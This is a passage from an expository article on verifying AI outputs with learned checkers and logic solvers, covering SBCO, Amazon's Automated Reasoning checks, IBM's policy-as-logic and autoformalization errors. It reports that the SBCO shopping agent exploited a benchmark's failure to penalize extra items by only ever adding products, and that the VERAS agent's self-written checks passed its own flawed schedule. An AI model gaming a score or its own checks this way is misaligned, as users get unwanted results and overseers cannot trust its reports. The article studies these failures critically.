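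The drawback is that less reliable candidates can veto correct solutions. The number of examples needed to limit such vetoes grows in proportion to the number of candidates, n, rather than log n. With a million candidates, the formula in the proof gives about 690 million examples for a checker that accepts at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems. Some sets of candidates need far fewer examples, such as those in which each candidate checks a list of rules, because combining two lists gives another list in the set. If no candidate is perfect, the checker may accept faulty solutions because no candidate is guaranteed to veto them.

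### Learned checkers in a planning agent

Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *SBCO*, accept that learned checkers make mistakes and use only the better ones. Their system improves an AI agent that plans trips or fills a shopping cart. For each constraint, such as staying within budget, a language model writes a checking program and revises it using the benchmark's own verdicts on earlier plans. The system uses the program only if its precision is at least 80% and its recall at least 55%. A checker that just met both thresholds would miss 45% of violations, and one in five of its alarms would be false. The checker in the arithmetic above would not qualify, because its precision is 70%.

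Most of the checkers that qualified did much better than this, with an average precision above 0.97. How well the system learned to check a constraint depended on the kind of constraint:

| What the program checks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trip stays within budget | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hotel is the highest rated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transfer times are reasonable | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Restaurant is the closest to an attraction | 0.00 | 0.00 |
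| Cart contains an unneeded product (hardest tasks) | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The programs did well where they could look up a value or do a sum. They failed on distances between places because the data had no field for them. The constraints in the last three rows did not qualify, so the system left them unchecked.

For travel plans, the finished system is stricter than its entry rule suggests. It repairs a plan only when the relevant checker has a precision of at least 0.98, or 0.999 for common sense, and keeps the repair only if fewer trusted checks fail afterwards. It still made some needless changes. On transfers between cities, it repaired about six plans and spoiled one.

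| Task | Average score, before | Average score, after | Solved completely, before | Solved completely, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 76 | 84 | 28% | 30% |
| Shopping | 83 | 94 | 50% | 79% |

Planning took about 25% longer with the checks. The scores include the system's training tasks, but it did about as well on its validation tasks. The number of completely solved trips rose only slightly, as one would expect when some constraints have no checker, because a trip with one unrepaired fault still fails.

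The shopping result needs more caution because the benchmark doesn't deduct points for extra items. The system learned this while optimizing its score, and its repair procedure adds products to the cart but never removes any. The score of 94 is therefore weak evidence about whether customers would get things they didn't ask for. Unrequested items were also what the learned checkers were worst at detecting.

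### Checking answers against a written policy

Companies have many rules in ordinary prose, such as refund policies, that a verifier cannot evaluate directly. Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that translates such a policy into logic and then checks a chatbot's answers against it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

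1. A language model turns the policy into variables and logical rules, which the customer's experts can inspect, test and correct.
2. For each answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim.
3. A logic solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver then determines whether the policy and premises prove the claim, contradict it, or leave it open.

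In their example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors may pay part of the price in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether this is enough, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the total is $35.75. With credits, the price before tax is $38.13, but the senior can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9, which brings the total with tax to $35.34. The solver found this combination and reported that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. Two Claude models had accepted the answer when An and colleagues asked them to judge it.

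Amazon's researchers compared the service with a language model acting as judge on a benchmark of about 1,700 answers:

| Method | Unsupported answers approved | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Service, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 92.7% |

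The service rarely approves an unsupported answer, but blocking every answer it doesn't approve would also block 85% of the correct ones. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes an alternative in which the solver's reasons go back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answer.

An and colleagues summarize the first row as "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that only ten of the roughly 1,700 decisions were wrong approvals. This measure does not count correct answers that the service fails to approve, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Read literally, that phrase means the share of correct answers that the service approves, which was 14.9% in the researchers' own test.

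### Errors of translation and errors of checking

A logic solver applies the rules it receives exactly, so the ten wrong approvals probably came from faulty translations or mistakes in the benchmark. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but raised the number of correct answers that were not approved from 814 to 962. Most of the missing approvals therefore have a cause other than disagreement among the translations. For example, an answer may leave out a premise that the proof needs, or the translated policy may lack a rule.

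An experiment at IBM shows more clearly where translation fails. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into logic once. Four other language models then extracted the facts from users' questions, and a solver worked out the answers. This system derives answers instead of checking them, but it needs the same two translations, of the policy and of the question.

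| Policy | Models with the policy in their prompt | Models with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% correct | 61–100% correct |
| Income tax | 0–7% | 31% for all four models |
| Basketball transfers | 25–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

On baggage fees, scores with the same translated policy ranged from 61% to 100% depending on the model, so the errors came from extracting the facts. On income tax, all four models scored 31%. They are unlikely to have all misread the questions equally often, so the fault is probably in the translated policy, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. A verifier that used this tax program would forbid the correct tax 69% of the time. On workplace conduct, the solver made little difference because the hard part was judging whether behaviour was acceptable, and a language model still did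 that.

Checking can also go wrong when a language model does part of it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) presents a checker that tests whether a text follows its instructions, and traces 41 of the checker's errors to their causes. In 24 cases, mostly ones where the checker wrongly approved a text, GPT-4.1 hallucinated, typically by altering the text instead of copying it into the checking program. Twelve errors were poor judgements about meaning, four followed failed attempts to write a checking program, and only one came from misreading an instruction.

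Translation errors are harder to notice than checking errors, because a proof about the wrong rule looks like a proof about the right one. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) had language models translate the requirements for four hardware designs into logic. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. When Shashank trusted these translations, a solver certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied.

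Missing or wrong requirements are most dangerous when the same system writes both the product and its checks. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with one robotic scope. Neither the agent's scheduling program nor the checks it wrote accounted for operating rooms sharing the scope, so the schedule passed even though it put the scope in two rooms at once. Ma and colleagues added a separate agent that looks for overlooked requirements and made other changes to the search for solutions. Together, these changes raised the share of planning tasks solved from 35.5% to 43.0% on a benchmark they had also used during development.

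Several groups therefore compare independent translations, as Amazon does. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Shashank's method accepts a requirement only if two separately written translations agree in the context of all the other requirements and a solver proves those requirements too. It certified none of the 244 hardware violations, but on the reference designs it accepted only 31 of 104 translated requirements, compared with 92 when Shashank simply trusted the translations.

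Two translations can agree and still be wrong when the original wording is ambiguous. In a second test, on ten programming tasks, Shashank's method certified three of 33 violations, all on one task where both translations and all three programs had misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Only the author of a policy can say what such a phrase means. Amazon likewise leaves the final review to its customers, and says in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

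In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested people on reviewing changes to formal policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time with a tool that wrote readable summaries of the requests a policy allows and checked those summaries against the policy.
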